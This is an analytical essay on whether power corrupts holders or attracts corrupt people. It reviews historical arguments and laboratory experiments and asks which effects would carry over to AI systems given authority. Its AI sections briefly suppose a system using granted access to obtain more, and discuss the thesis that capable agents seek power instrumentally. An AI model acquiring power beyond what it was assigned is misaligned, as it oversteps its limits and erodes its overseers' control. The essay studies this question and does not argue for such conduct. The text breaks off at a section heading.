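# Assigned and acquired power: which human power holders an advanced AI system resembles

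## Two reasons why powerful people may behave worse

People who hold power over others have a reputation for behaving badly, and there are two common explanations. The first is that power corrupts, meaning that office, money or command makes people behave worse than they would have without it. The second is that people already inclined to behave badly are the ones who seek power and get it. Both could be true, and for most purposes it hardly matters how much each contributes, because the person in power behaves badly either way.

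Which of the two reasons is correct matters more for artificial intelligence. Developers and their customers now give AI systems work that carries some authority, such as screening applicants, making purchases or running other software, and the record of human rulers is an obvious place to look for a warning. But AI systems are assigned this authority and don't compete for it. If rulers behave badly because holding office changes them, the record might still apply to AI. If they behave badly because of who gets the office, the record applies to AI only to the extent that some part of how an AI system is made resembles a contest for power.

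In an early, slightly odd case, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a "virtual minister" for public procurement, in September 2025, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026). Rama, who calls Albania a country of cousins, argued that technology has no friends and does not fear reprisals. The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or aided a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. Anti-corruption prosecutors later put the two officials who had designed Diella under house arrest, in a case that includes allegations of rigged tenders. El País reports no convictions. Diella probably never held much power. Rama said that the government was not delegating final decisions, and the government's own account of its procurement reform, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të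 Përqendruar, më shumë transparencë*, also describes technology supporting each step while people decide. Rama's argument is still relevant here because it concerns what kind of power holder a machine would be.

### Acton's letter and Cotra's essay

Lord Acton, a Catholic historian, wrote that "power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely" in a letter dated April 5, 1887, now in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*. He was writing to Mandell Creighton, an English clergyman whose history of the papacy he had reviewed critically. Acton could not see how Creighton could call the later medieval papacy tolerant when the popes of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries had set up the Inquisition. He also rejected Creighton's view that historians should judge popes and kings with a presumption in their favour. Acton thought any presumption should be against the holders of power,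 and should grow as their power grew.

People quote the next sentence of the letter less often. In it Acton says that great men are almost always bad men even when they have only influence, and that authority then adds a corruption of its own. This comes close to stating both explanations together, with some badness present before the office and more of it afterwards. (The reading is not airtight. Influence is a kind of power too, and perhaps it also corrupts.)

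Acton's evidence is not enough to separate the two explanations. His list of wicked men in authority includes Luther, Calvin, Henry VIII, Cromwell and Louis XIV. Cromwell fought his way to power, while Louis XIV inherited the throne at the age of four, but no one knows how either man would have behaved as a private citizen. On the economics site Econlib, a commenter on Acton's letter argued that positions of power "are not assigned randomly", since most people who hold them wanted them.

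Creighton conceded some points in his reply, particularly about Sixtus IV, the pope who authorised the Spanish Inquisition. But he described the rulers he wrote about as men like himself, "sorely tempted by the possession of power" and constrained by the institutions they represented. This is also a claim about how office affects people, though Creighton judged them more gently. The historian Herbert Butterfield, in a text held by the online library Eliohs, noticed that Acton's thesis could excuse a ruler as easily as condemn him. A ruler was partly unlucky if his office would have corrupted anyone who held it.

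Ajeya Cotra's essay *Does power corrupt?* is a short modern statement of the rival explanation. Cotra addresses people in the effective altruism movement who wonder whether to accumulate power now in order to do good with it later. Her example is Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Cotra thinks his billions changed him very little, though many people treat him as a case of corruption by power. She sees him as an example of a different pattern, "the corrupt gain power", in which people who reach the top tend to be the ones who wanted it badly enough to sacrifice norms, comfort and happiness for it.

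Cotra points out that the two claims have nearly opposite implications for a good person. Someone good who believes that power corrupts should avoid it, while someone who believes only that corrupt people tend to win it should compete for it, to make up for them. Cotra suspects that the second pattern is more robust, though she offers no data. She also allows that power can make people worse. Those around a powerful person want favours, which distorts what that person hears, and a comfortable life is hard to give up. Getting and keeping power may also require doing harm.

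A reader's comment under the essay challenges the contrast. Suppose I don't know myself perfectly and so allow a 10 percent chance that I am the sort of person who would use power for evil. If the evil version of me is much more likely to succeed in getting power, then perhaps I am evil in 30 to 50 percent of the cases in which I end up powerful. The reader does not say how much more likely, but the evil version would have to be about four times as likely to succeed for the 30 percent figure, and nine times for the 50 percent figure. Nothing in the comment supports such large ratios, but the logic is sound. The claim that the corrupt gain power is also a reason for caution when people apply it to themselves, and Cotra's opposite advice is safe only for people who are quite sure of their own character.

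The political scientist Brian Klaas, the guest on Art of Manliness' *How Power Corrupts*, holds that power both attracts corrupt people and makes people worse, and that institutions have to work on both problems. But selection might instead favour considerate people. *Avoiding the Perils of Power* (Dorf, 2016) summarises the psychologist Dacher Keltner's claim that, in many settings, considerate people are more likely than bullies to gain power because others prefer to give it to someone who will use it for the common good. If Keltner is right, the powerful start out better than average, and will behave worse than others only if whatever goes wrong afterwards outweighs that advantage.

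### What the terms mean

Power here means the ability to control resources or outcomes that others depend on. Writers on AI risk often use a broader notion. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales follows them in treating power as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals, with money as the simplest example. He separates this from power over a person, which is the ability to get someone to do what they would not otherwise do. Power over others need not be abusive. One of his examples is an honourable basketball coach, who directs the players with their consent and for their benefit. Holding power therefore does not determine how a person or system behaves, so conduct has to be measured separately.

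Assigned power is power that someone else gives to a holder who did not compete for it, such as a juror. The assignment is random when chance alone picks the holder, as in a lottery or an experiment. Acquired power is power that the holder gained by seeking it, whether by application, contest or seizure. One holder can have both kinds. A regent appointed by a council may later seize the crown, and an AI system might likewise use the access its developers gave it to obtain more.

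The causal effect of power is the difference that holding power makes to the holder's conduct. Power can have this effect without changing the holder's character, as when an official steals only because nobody audits the office. The selection effect is the difference between holders and other people that existed before the holders had power. The effect of the contest, which is whatever competing for power or defending it does to a person, fits neither category neatly. If a politician learned to lie during the campaign, a comparison made on the first day in office would count the lying as selection, although the pursuit of power produced it.

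### Splitting the gap into two parts

Economists and statisticians have a standard way to write this down. Give every person two possible outcomes: Y1, how that person behaves with power, and Y0, how the same person behaves without it. Only one of the two ever happens. Write E[ ] for an average over a group. What an observer can see is the average conduct of holders with power and of non-holders without it, and the gap between them splits as follows:

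E[Y1 | holder] − E[Y0 | non-holder] = (E[Y1 | holder] − E[Y0 | holder]) + (E[Y0 | holder] − E[Y0 | non-holder])

The first bracket is the causal effect of power on those who hold it, which is the difference between how they behave with power and how they would have behaved without it. The second bracket is the selection effect, which is the difference between how holders and non-holders would behave if neither group had power. The term E[Y0 | holder] appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels and we cannot work out its size from the raw gap.

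Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 percent of power holders abuse their position by taking advantage of people who rely on them, while 10 percent of non-holders behave as badly. Suppose also that 22 percent of the holders would have behaved as badly in the ordinary positions they would otherwise have had. Of the 20-point gap between holders and non-holders, 8 points are then causal (30 minus 22) and 12 are selection (22 minus 10). An observer who knew only the 30 and 10 percent figures could not work out this split. The table keeps those two figures fixed and varies the 22 percent figure, which nobody can observe.

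| Holders who would behave badly without power (invented) | Causal part | Selection part | Visible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| 22% | 8 points | 12 points | 20 points |
| 10% | 20 points | 0 points | 20 points |
| 6% | 24 points | −4 points | 20 points |

The top row is a world in which corrupt people gain power and power changes nobody. In the third row, power causes the whole gap in behavior. The bottom row is the kind of world Keltner describes, in which power holders started out as better people than the rest, so the effect of power on them is larger than the gap.

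Selection can make something beneficial look harmful. In *The Experimental Ideal*, the economists Angrist and Pischke compare Americans who had spent a night in hospital during the past year with those who had not. On a scale where 1 is excellent health and 5 is poor, the hospital group averaged 2.79 and the others 2.07. It is more likely that sick people go to hospital than that hospitals make people sick, and the difference in health beforehand can be large enough to hide a real benefit completely. A historian who attributes the misdeeds of kings to kingship is making the same kind of comparison.

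The two parts can also interact, because power may affect people who seek it more than it would affect people picked at random. An ambitious person may have plans that only power makes possible, whereas a reluctant one might just do the job. *Potential Outcomes Causal Model*, a chapter in Scott Cunningham's textbook *Causal Inference: The Mixtape*, adds a third term for this. The visible gap then equals the average effect of power on everyone, plus the selection effect, plus the share of non-holders multiplied by the difference between the effect on holders and the effect on non-holders.

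In the same invented example, suppose one person in ten holds power, and power would move the other nine only from 10 percent to 13. The effect of power is then 8 points for holders and 3 for everyone else, which averages to 3.5 over the population. The third term is 0.9 times the 5-point difference between those effects, or 4.5 points. Adding the 3.5 points, the 4.5 points and the 12 points of selection gives 20 again.

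The 3.5 is the effect an experiment would find if it gave power to people chosen at random from this population. Because the choice wouldn't depend on character, the chosen and the unchosen would on average behave alike without power and respond alike to it, so the selection effect and the third term would both vanish. The experiment would therefore estimate the effect of power on people in general, which may be well below its effect on those who actually rise to power.

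Power does not fully meet two assumptions of this method. The method assumes that everyone who receives the treatment gets the same dose, but a shift supervisor has much less power than an absolute monarch. It also assumes that treating one person doesn't affect others, but giving one person power usually makes someone else dependent. "Without power" can mean either having no subordinates or having a boss, so a study that compares bosses with subordinates may measure the effects of subordination as much as those of power.

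### Which parts could carry over to AI

These AI systems are mostly built on language models. A developer first trains a large neural network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of mostly human writing, including a great deal about kings, managers and criminals. The model can then continue almost any text, in almost any character's voice. The developer trains it further, partly on examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things, a scoring system rates the results, and training makes behaviour that scored well more likely. The developer tests many versions, drops most of them and releases one. The developer or a customer may then connect the model to tools and give it a role that runs over many steps, which makes it a language-model agent. Any authority it has at the outset comes from this last decision.

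An AI system in that position looks at first like an official chosen by lottery. It did not apply or compete for the role, so on this analogy the selection effect is absent and only the causal effect could carry over. In the invented figures, the relevant number would be closer to 3.5 points than to 20. Even the causal effect carries over only if its cause in humans is also present in the AI. If power corrupts people through an evolved adaptation, as some writers hold, a model did not inherit that adaptation, though it may have learned the pattern from human text. If power corrupts by removing the penalties for bad conduct, the effect could appear in any agent that behaved well only because of those penalties.

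If an AI is more like a winning candidate, the selection effect applies again. The developer did choose this version over others, after training that rewarded some behaviour and not other behaviour. The effect then depends on the selection criterion. It could be something like the 12 points in the example if the criterion happens to favour ruthless pursuit of a score, or below zero if the criterion favours consideration for others, as Keltner thinks happens among people.

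Some theorists claim that a capable agent has reason to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. This tendency does not correspond to either part of the human gap. If every version of a system had it, it would raise the rate of bad conduct equally among the systems that receive authority and those that do not, so the difference between them would stay the same. The tendency would instead be reflected in the baseline rate, which is 10 percent among non-holders in the example. Data on human rulers cannot be used to estimate that rate for a machine.

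## What power does to people who receive it by chance

Experimenters, unlike historians, can assign power by lot. This removes the selection effect, so any remaining gap between people with power and people without it is due to either power or luck. In a small experiment, the draw can still put more selfish people in one group, so researchers report a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if power made no difference. By convention, they treat a p-value below .05 as evidence of a real effect.

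Researchers create power in three main ways. They give participants real control over what other people earn, assign them a role such as manager in a made-up task, or ask them to recall a time when they had power over someone. Real control comes closest to what Acton was writing about, though on a small scale.

### Bosses and kings

In *Bosses and Kings*, Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) gave one player in each group of four power by letting that player move last. They put 280 undergraduates in Georgia and Indiana into 70 anonymous groups. Each group played one game, once, for real money.

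In the public good game, each player starts with $10 and decides how much of it, x, to put into a group fund. The experimenters triple the fund and divide it equally, so player i earns

10 − x_i + 3(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4)/4

Each dollar a player contributes returns 75 cents to each of the four players, so the giver loses 25 cents while the group as a whole gains $2. The group earns $120 if everyone contributes everything and $40 if nobody contributes.

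The common pool game starts from the other end. The $120 is already in a shared pool, and each player decides how much, z, to take out, up to $30. Every $3 that a player takes adds only $1 to that player's own earnings, so player i earns

z_i/3 + (120 − z_1 − z_2 − z_3 − z_4)/4

Selfish players would take the full $30 each and leave the group with $40. The two games offer the same possible earnings and differ only in whether players start with private or shared money.

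Cox and colleagues ran each game in three versions. In the baseline, all four players choose at the same time. In the boss version, three players choose first, and a randomly selected fourth sees the result and then chooses under the same limits. In the king version, the fourth player also goes last but without those limits, and can take what the others have put into the fund or empty the pool.

Groups earned less on average with a boss than in the baseline, and even less with a king. The boss's effect was borderline significant in the public good game (p = .05) and not significant in the common pool game (p = .71). Groups with a king earned significantly less than in the baseline in both games (p < .01).

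Kings' behavior is clearest in the common pool. The three first movers each left an average of $13.41 of the $30 they could have taken, so the king found about $70 in the pool. Kings took about $48 of it, $18.16 more than anyone else was allowed to take. By the payoff formula, the average king earned only about $4 more than by taking nothing, while each of the other three players earned about $12 less than if the king had taken nothing. The group ended up with roughly $55 of a possible $120.

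The role need not have made anyone greedier to produce these results. A boss who would like to take from the fund can only contribute nothing, whereas a king with the same wish can take from it. Cox and colleagues attribute the difference between bosses and kings to their options rather than to a change in their preferences. This is still a causal effect of power, of a kind that could carry over to a machine.

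The kings caused only some of the losses, because people without power also lost money by protecting themselves. The first movers knew that someone with a king's powers would move after them, and they cooperated less than players in the baseline did (p = .01 in the public good game and .02 in the common pool game).

The experimenters doubled the number of king groups, to 19 per game, after seeing a striking difference between the two king games. They reasonably wanted to check that the difference was not a fluke of small numbers, but the final averages still include the striking first half and may be somewhat too large.

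### More followers and more options

A king's power is either limited or not, but Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, varied how much power leaders had by changing the number of followers and the number of ways to divide the money.

Their first experiment used 478 students at a Swiss business school. Of these, 162 became leaders by chance, each with one or three followers who sat in the same room and had no say in the leader's choice. By default, a leader received 220 points and each follower 190, with 100 points worth $5.60. The leader could instead give everyone 210 points, or choose an antisocial option, which added 50 points to the leader's pay and took 60 points in total from the followers. Some leaders had a fourth option, which added 150 points for the leader and took 180 from the followers. Everyone played anonymously,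 each leader chose once, and the instructions did not label any option antisocial. The table gives the estimated probability that a leader chose an option that harmed the group.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Two more followers made leaders about 20 percentage points more likely to harm the group, and so did one more option. Leaders with both were twice as likely to do so as leaders with neither. Power itself may not explain the increase. The extra option was also more profitable, and a leader who turns down an extra $2.80 might accept an extra $8.40. Leaders with more followers also did less harm to each one, because the antisocial option took 60 points from a single follower but only 20 from each of three. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this second problem but reply that real power often works the same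 way, since an official who steals from the treasury takes very little from each taxpayer.

In the second experiment, 168 leaders each made 15 decisions. Before anyone knew who would lead, the participants voted on what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3 percent picked the antisocial option, and the researchers told everyone the result. All the leaders made their first five decisions with one follower and three options. Then 72 of them, chosen at random, got two more followers for the next five decisions, and for the last five they also got the very antisocial option. The other 96 leaders kept one follower and three options throughout.

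The estimated share of leaders who made the antisocial choice in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 to 25 and then 39 percent among those who gained power. Among the others, it was 14, 13 and 15 percent. Most of the rise came with the new option. The additional followers alone had a smaller and less certain effect (p = .06).

Bendahan and colleagues also report that, of the leaders who had not endorsed the antisocial option beforehand, 47 percent of those with low power never chose it in the last ten rounds, against 19 percent of those with high power. This starker comparison probably overstates the effect of power, because the leaders who were about to gain power by chance were already making somewhat more antisocial choices in the first stage, when everyone had the same power (a correlation of .17). Comparing how much each group changed is safer. The share who always made the antisocial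 choice rose by 19 percentage points among leaders with high power and by 1 point among those with low power, which puts the effect of power at about 18 points.

More than half of the low-power leaders also broke the norm at least once. Even they had complete control over another person's pay, so the experiment compares more power with less and cannot show how the same students would have behaved with none.

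Participants had filled in a personality questionnaire weeks earlier, and those who scored high on honesty made fewer antisocial choices at the start. But honesty did not significantly reduce the increase in antisocial choices that came with power, and Bendahan and colleagues conclude that it did not shield leaders from corruption. That is a fair summary of their data, but 168 leaders are few for detecting a difference between two effects, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest amount of protection. Honest leaders also started from a lower level, so an equal rise would still leave them behaving better than dishonest ones.

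### A null result on sharing information

Power does not seem to make people more selfish in every respect. In *When those who know do share*, Scholl, Landkammer and Sassenberg (2019) expected powerful people to keep useful information from their teammates, and tested this in five experiments with 1,305 participants in total.

In one of the five experiments, students answered a "leadership questionnaire" that supposedly decided who in a group of three would be the manager and who would be the workers, but the experimenters assigned the roles at random. The manager was to direct the building of a puzzle and then evaluate the workers, and the evaluation would decide how the group divided 15 tickets in a lottery for a €50 voucher. While they waited, the participants took part in a supposedly unrelated study, a riddle about a monk's buried treasure. Each participant had a letter with 12 pieces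 of information, including three that were important and that no one else had, and nobody could find the treasure unless the letter owners shared. The other four experiments used a business simulation in which participants both had high or low power and shared information.

The first three experiments had between 123 and 185 participants each, and their results largely supported the prediction. The average effect was a correlation of .18, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Scholl and colleagues considered these samples too small, so they registered their plans and repeated the third experiment twice, with 323 and 547 people. They had planned for samples large enough to give a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect the size of the earlier average. Across all five experiments, they found weak to no evidence that power reduces sharing.

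The students who became managers in the puzzle experiment, however, believed they had earned the role, not received it by chance. The study also had no neutral group, so the comparison may partly reflect how having a boss affected the workers.

This null result may be compatible with the experiments on money. A king or a leader with a fourth option has a new way to profit, which is part of what makes them powerful. A manager who withholds a clue about buried treasure gains little more than a worker could by doing the same. If power works mainly by adding profitable options, it should affect how people divide money more than how they share clues. This explanation is only an inference from different experiments, none of which tested it directly.

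### How well each method holds up

Of the three methods, giving people real control over others' pay has the best evidence behind it, though from only a few studies. Both experiments by Bendahan and colleagues found that leaders with more power made more antisocial choices. In a different game, American students given the role of king took more than those given the role of boss. These findings support one another, but none of these teams exactly repeated another's experiment, which would have been a stricter test.

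The effects of assigned roles look less reliable, at least for information sharing, where the effect appeared in small samples and faded in larger ones. Effects from other small studies that assign roles would probably fade too, unless someone has already repeated those studies with more people.

It is less clear how reliably the effects of recalling power replicate, but even a reliable effect would mainly be an effect of thinking about power. Bendahan and colleagues point out that remembering power is not the same as having it when making a decision, and that participants who remember or imagine having power may guess what the experimenter hopes to see. The choices participants then make are also often hypothetical or for small amounts of money.

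Reviews can make the case that power corrupts look stronger than it is by mixing experiments with other kinds of evidence. *On power and its corrupting effects* (Tobore, 2023) describes power as reducing empathy and promoting overconfidence and entitlement. To support the claim that power makes people feel above the rules, it cites a finding that drivers of more expensive cars are less likely to yield to pedestrians. The drivers were not randomly assigned their cars, so the finding could just as well reflect the kind of person who buys an expensive one.

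Fraud is a separate concern in this field. Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist whose work included papers on power and morality, fabricated data on a large scale. He was not an author of any of the studies described above.

### What the effect depends on

How much harm people do with power they receive by chance depends most clearly on how much they can take. In the common pool game, a boss who moved last under the ordinary limit did the group no detectable harm, while a king without the limit did a great deal of harm.

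Accountability should matter for a similar reason, but these experiments provide little evidence of how much, because their designers mostly removed it. Kings and leaders acted anonymously, and nobody could punish them afterwards. Bendahan and colleagues note that most real leaders consider the chance of getting caught, and suggest adding that risk to future games, with heavy losses for leaders who are caught. The current estimates apply to power with almost no accountability.

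How a holder sees the situation also seems to matter. First movers left the kings similar amounts in both of Cox and colleagues' games, but kings went $18.16 beyond the ordinary limit in the common pool and only 63 cents beyond the equivalent point in the public good game. Cox and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that people respond to how generously others have treated them. The fund in the public good game is empty until the other players contribute, so whatever the king finds there is a gift. The common pool starts full, and the king comes to it after the others have taken from it. The theory predicts the difference between the games, but it fits the results less well than one would want, because the kings' choices did not depend significantly on how much the others had actually left.

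People may also see power as either a responsibility or an opportunity. Telling participants to do well as a group, as Scholl and colleagues did, seemed to help both the powerful and the powerless share information. A shared goal may therefore be useful, but it doesn't seem to address an effect specific to power. Most of the Swiss leaders had said that a responsible leader would leave the default alone, but knowing this was not enough to ensure that they did so.

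The effects of power may also depend on what people are like before they receive it. Bendahan and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh, in which power led to more selfish behaviour among people who treat relationships as exchanges than among those who feel responsible for the other person's needs. They also cite DeCelles and colleagues, who found in 2012 that power made people more self-interested when morality was a less important part of how they saw themselves. These results are hard to reconcile with the finding that honesty offered no protection. A questionnaire about honesty may measure something different from the traits in these studies, or one of the results may be due to chance.

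In Bendahan and colleagues' own data, testosterone, measured in saliva some weeks before the game, was the trait that made a difference. Power increased antisocial choices more than twice as much among leaders with high testosterone as among those with low testosterone, after adjustment for sex. Mead (2018) then proposed that power corrupts by increasing narcissism, particularly a sense of entitlement, and expected this increase to be greatest in people with high testosterone. But the Swiss experiment randomized only power, not testosterone, so something else associated with testosterone might be responsible.

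### The size of the effect and the limits of the laboratory

Power has a fairly large causal effect when it gives people new ways to profit at others' expense and nobody can hold them to account. In those conditions, it raised the rate of harmful choices by about 20 to 40 percentage points in a single decision and by roughly 18 points over repeated decisions. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size, which depends on how tempting the experimenters made the options. In other situations the effect is small at best, and Scholl and colleagues looked for it with large samples and could not confirm it.

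All of this evidence comes from studies of brief, minor power. The first Swiss experiment took about 15 minutes, and its leaders earned $15.60 on average. Leaders in the longer one averaged $59.21, which is good pay for a student but very little compared with the value of a government contract. Most participants in the money games were students of about 21, dealing with strangers they could not identify. They knew their power would end with the session.

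Some of the ways power might corrupt people take much longer than a laboratory experiment. The leaders did not face the flattery and requests for favours that Cotra describes, and 15 decisions are too few for anyone to get used to a comfortable life. People with lasting power might behave worse for these reasons. But real officials usually have colleagues, auditors and a reputation to think about, and some come to care about the job. The laboratory figures could therefore be too low or too high for a real office. An experimenter who offers people an option to take more may also suggest that taking it is acceptable.

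The participants also did nothing to get their power and could do nothing to keep it. A king who emptied the pool did not lose the position, because the game was over, and a leader who treated followers well did not gain more followers. Outside the laboratory, people often have to compete for power and then defend it. An experiment that assigns power by lot cannot measure any effect this has on them.

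## Who seeks power, and what competing for it does

Most managers and ministers applied, campaigned or worked towards promotion to get their jobs. Experiments that assign power by lot deliberately leave this out, and Houdek (2017), in *A Perspective on Research on Dishonesty*, argues that the omission limits what we can learn from them about real organisations. In one well-known study, researchers gave participants a maths task and let some of them destroy the evidence of how well they had done. Cheating stayed low however much evidence people could destroy. Houdek asks what would happen if an employer advertised a job in which workers received whatever they claimed and nobody checked. The applicants would probably not be a random sample, so the low rate of cheating in the laboratory might be a poor guide to how they would behave.

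Some considerate people may avoid positions of power because these involve many choices between being generous and being selfish. Houdek describes an experiment in which participants could either divide $10 with another person or take $9 and leave, in which case the other person never learned about the game. About a third took the $9, even though they could have kept the whole $10. They seem to have paid a dollar to avoid having to make such a choice.

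### Dominance and cheating

In *Cheating at the Top*, Kim and Guinote (2021) looked for a selection effect more directly. They suspected that powerful people often seem dishonest because dominant people are both more dishonest and more likely to gain power. In five studies with 1,366 participants, they used questionnaire items such as "Others know it is better to let me have my way" to measure trait dominance, a stable tendency to get one's way by forceful and assertive behaviour. They also measured prestige, the feeling of being respected and admired, because respect is another route to power.

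In the first study, 204 students threw a die twice in private and reported the total, which decided how many raffle tickets they received. Nobody could tell whether a particular student had lied, but dominant students reported higher totals than others. Luck doesn't depend on personality, so the likely reason is that more of them lied. Prestige had no significant link with the totals.

The second study tested 179 employees from various industries. Each threw a virtual die five times and needed a total of at least 14 to qualify for a well-paid extra task. The program always produced a total of 12, but 35 percent of the employees falsely claimed 14 or more. Kim and Guinote counted employees as powerful if they supervised others and ranked in the middle or upper levels of their organisation. Powerful employees were more likely to lie and were somewhat more dominant, averaging 3.50 on a seven-point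 scale compared with 3.18 for the rest.

The fifth study found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. In the summer of 2020, 664 members of local Facebook groups in a large European city reported how closely they had followed the Covid-19 lockdown rules. Among those with jobs, supervisors reported breaking the rules somewhat more than other employees did, and they were also more dominant.

In the other two studies, the researchers controlled who had power. In the third, they randomly assigned 141 students to be the manager or the assistant of an imaginary art gallery, and the manager's evaluation decided the size of the assistant's prize in a voucher lottery. The students then tried some puzzles, half of which had no solution, and could skip a second test if they claimed to have solved enough. Students in a trial run were so unwilling to lie on university premises that Kim and Guinote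 instead measured moral disengagement, the habit of interpreting one's own wrongdoing as acceptable. In the fourth study, they asked 178 working adults to write about having power over someone or being in someone else's power, and then paid them for each puzzle they claimed to have solved.

The table gives the correlations with dishonesty in each study.

| Study | Measure of dishonesty | Kind of power | Correlation with dominance | Correlation with power |
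|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reported die throws | None measured | .26 | – |
| 2 | False claim about a virtual die | Position at work | .22 | .17 |
| 3 | Moral disengagement | Randomly assigned manager | .22 | −.15 |
| 4 | Puzzles claimed as solved | Randomly assigned memory of power | .18 | .08 |
| 5 | Breaking Covid-19 rules | Position at work | .14 | .09 |

Dominance predicts dishonesty more consistently than power does. Its correlation with dishonesty is positive and statistically significant in all five studies, although never large. Power correlates significantly with dishonesty only in the two studies of people's real jobs, where selection could have produced the correlation.

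Kim and Guinote then asked whether dominance could account for the link between power in real jobs and dishonesty. They used regression to estimate that link among employees of similar dominance and prestige. It was no longer statistically significant in the second study (p = .082, up from .029) or the fifth (p = .073, up from .035). Kim and Guinote conclude that self-selection, rather than power itself, may explain why dishonesty seems common among powerful people.

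That conclusion is stronger than these numbers support. In the second study, the estimated effect of power fell only from .360 to .299 when dominance and prestige were added to the analysis. In the fifth, it fell from .121 to .103. About five sixths of the link between power and dishonesty remained in both studies. The p-values rose above .05 because they were already close to it, and a p-value of .082 doesn't mean that the effect is zero.

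In the fourth study, the link between dominance and cheating also lost significance (p rose from .046 to .088) once Kim and Guinote controlled for how much participants had enjoyed the writing task and how motivated they were to do well. They still describe dominance as related to dishonesty, which is reasonable, but the result for power at work should be treated the same way.

If having a senior job makes people more forceful, some of the dominance that Kim and Guinote measured among supervisors is a result of power. Controlling for dominance would then remove part of power's causal effect as well as the selection effect. Kim and Guinote recognised this problem, and in their third and fourth studies they measured dominance a week or more before they assigned power. They couldn't do this in the studies of people who already had their jobs, which are the ones that show a link between power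 and dishonesty. On the other hand, dominance is only one of the traits that might help people rise, so the five sixths of the link that remained could come from power itself or from traits that nobody measured.

Power and dominance may also interact. In the fifth study, more dominant people broke more lockdown rules if they had power at work, but dominance had no detectable relationship with rule-breaking among employees without power (p = .89). The difference between the two groups fell just short of significance (p = .053), and the second, third and fourth studies found nothing similar, so it may be due to chance. If the difference is real, power has more effect on the people who tend to rise to it, and neither selection nor corruption alone describes them well.

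The randomly assigned managers were less morally disengaged than their assistants, which is harder to reconcile with the usual view of power. The difference was at the edge of significance (p = .052, or .038 after controlling for dominance and prestige). Kim and Guinote think the status of the role may have made managers feel responsible, though they did not test this. Another possible reason is that the managers, unlike the kings in the money games, had no more to gain from behaving badly than anyone else did. Moral disengagement is also a set of attitudes, and people with strict attitudes sometimes cheat, so the managers would not necessarily have behaved better than their assistants.

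The same study offers some evidence about who wants power. Dominant students who had to be assistants rated their role about a point lower on a seven-point scale than less dominant assistants did. It is less clear whether dominant students particularly liked being managers. The regression shows that they did, but the table of average ratings shows almost no difference. People could move up a hierarchy because they dislike taking orders, not only because they love giving them.

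### Who answers the advertisement

People in senior jobs have passed through many stages of selection, starting with their own decision to apply. The best-known dispute about that first stage concerns the Stanford prison experiment. In August 1971, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo and his team advertised for male students to take part in "a psychological study of prison life" at $15 a day. They chose the 24 most stable and mature of the 75 men who responded, and randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison in a Stanford University basement. Zimbardo had planned to run the study for two weeks but stopped it after six days because the guards were abusing the prisoners.

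Zimbardo took the result as evidence that a powerful situation can make ordinary people cruel. Zimbardo (2018) still described it as a warning of what might happen to "any of us". The random assignment supports part of this, because the guards did not differ systematically from the prisoners beforehand. But all the men had answered an advertisement about prison life, so we cannot tell from the experiment how men who ignored the advertisement would have behaved as guards.

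More than thirty years later, the psychologists Carnahan and McFarland ran the advertisement again for *Let’s Go Directly to Jail!*, a manuscript they later published as *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment* (2007). They placed the advertisement in student newspapers in Kentucky and Tennessee, raising the pay to $70 a day for inflation. Other newspapers carried the same text without the words "of prison life". Applicants filled in personality questionnaires, and the researchers excluded 48 who reported mental health problems, a criminal record or repeated antisocial behaviour, in themselves or, in some cases, in their families. This left 30 volunteers for the prison study and 61 for the one that didn't mention prison.

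The prison volunteers scored higher on aggression, authoritarianism, narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and social dominance (support for some groups ranking above others). They scored lower on empathy and altruism. The differences were modest, between a quarter and two thirds of a point on a five-point scale for most traits, and the prison volunteers were not extreme as a group. A statistical model based only on personality correctly predicted which advertisement a volunteer had answered in 80 percent of cases. But guessing "ordinary study" every time would have been right in 67 percent of cases, because twice as many people volunteered for it.

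The prison volunteers might have shaped their answers to seem suitable for a prison study. Carnahan and McFarland tested this by asking other students to fill in the questionnaires as if they were applying to one study or the other, and the two groups' answers did not differ. A more serious limitation is that no prison study took place, so we don't know how the volunteers would have behaved as guards. Most of them probably expected to be prisoners. The advertisement may have attracted men drawn to a harsh environment more than men who wanted authority over others.

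The original participants in the Stanford study averaged about 4.57 on a scale of authoritarian attitudes, against 3.78 in the large sample used to develop the scale and 4.73 among inmates of San Quentin prison. This suggests that selection affected the Stanford study too. But the participants assigned to be prisoners scored higher than those assigned to be guards, 4.78 to 4.36, so authoritarian attitudes can't explain why the guards were the ones who became abusive.

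Haney and Zimbardo replied in 2009 that psychologists were again blaming individual traits for behaviour that the situation had produced. McFarland and Carnahan (2009), in *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants*, answered that the Stanford study takes too little account of how people choose situations and are chosen for them. The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. The role clearly changed what the guards did, since they and the prisoners came from the same group of volunteers, but the advertisement may have attracted men whom that role affected unusually strongly. Carnahan and McFarland suggest, in a passage quoted in The Psychologist, that such people "mutually weakened each other's constraints against abuse".

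The Stanford study is doubtful evidence even for the effect of the role, so it cannot settle the matter. Banuazizi and Movahedi objected in 1975 that participants may have acted out stereotypes of guards and prisoners because they sensed what the experimenters expected. Decades later, other critics added that the guards' instructions practically amounted to approval of dehumanising treatment. A guest post for Retraction Watch, *Should Zimbardo’s Stanford Prison Experiment be retracted?*, raised that question because of Le Texier's (2019) findings. In *Beyond the banality of evil*, Haslam and Reicher argue that perpetrators act thoughtfully, creatively and with conviction. They reject the idea behind the popular reading of the study, that ordinary people commit atrocities without awareness or choice. If they are right, what people believe when they enter a role should matter as much as the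 role itself.

### What competing might add

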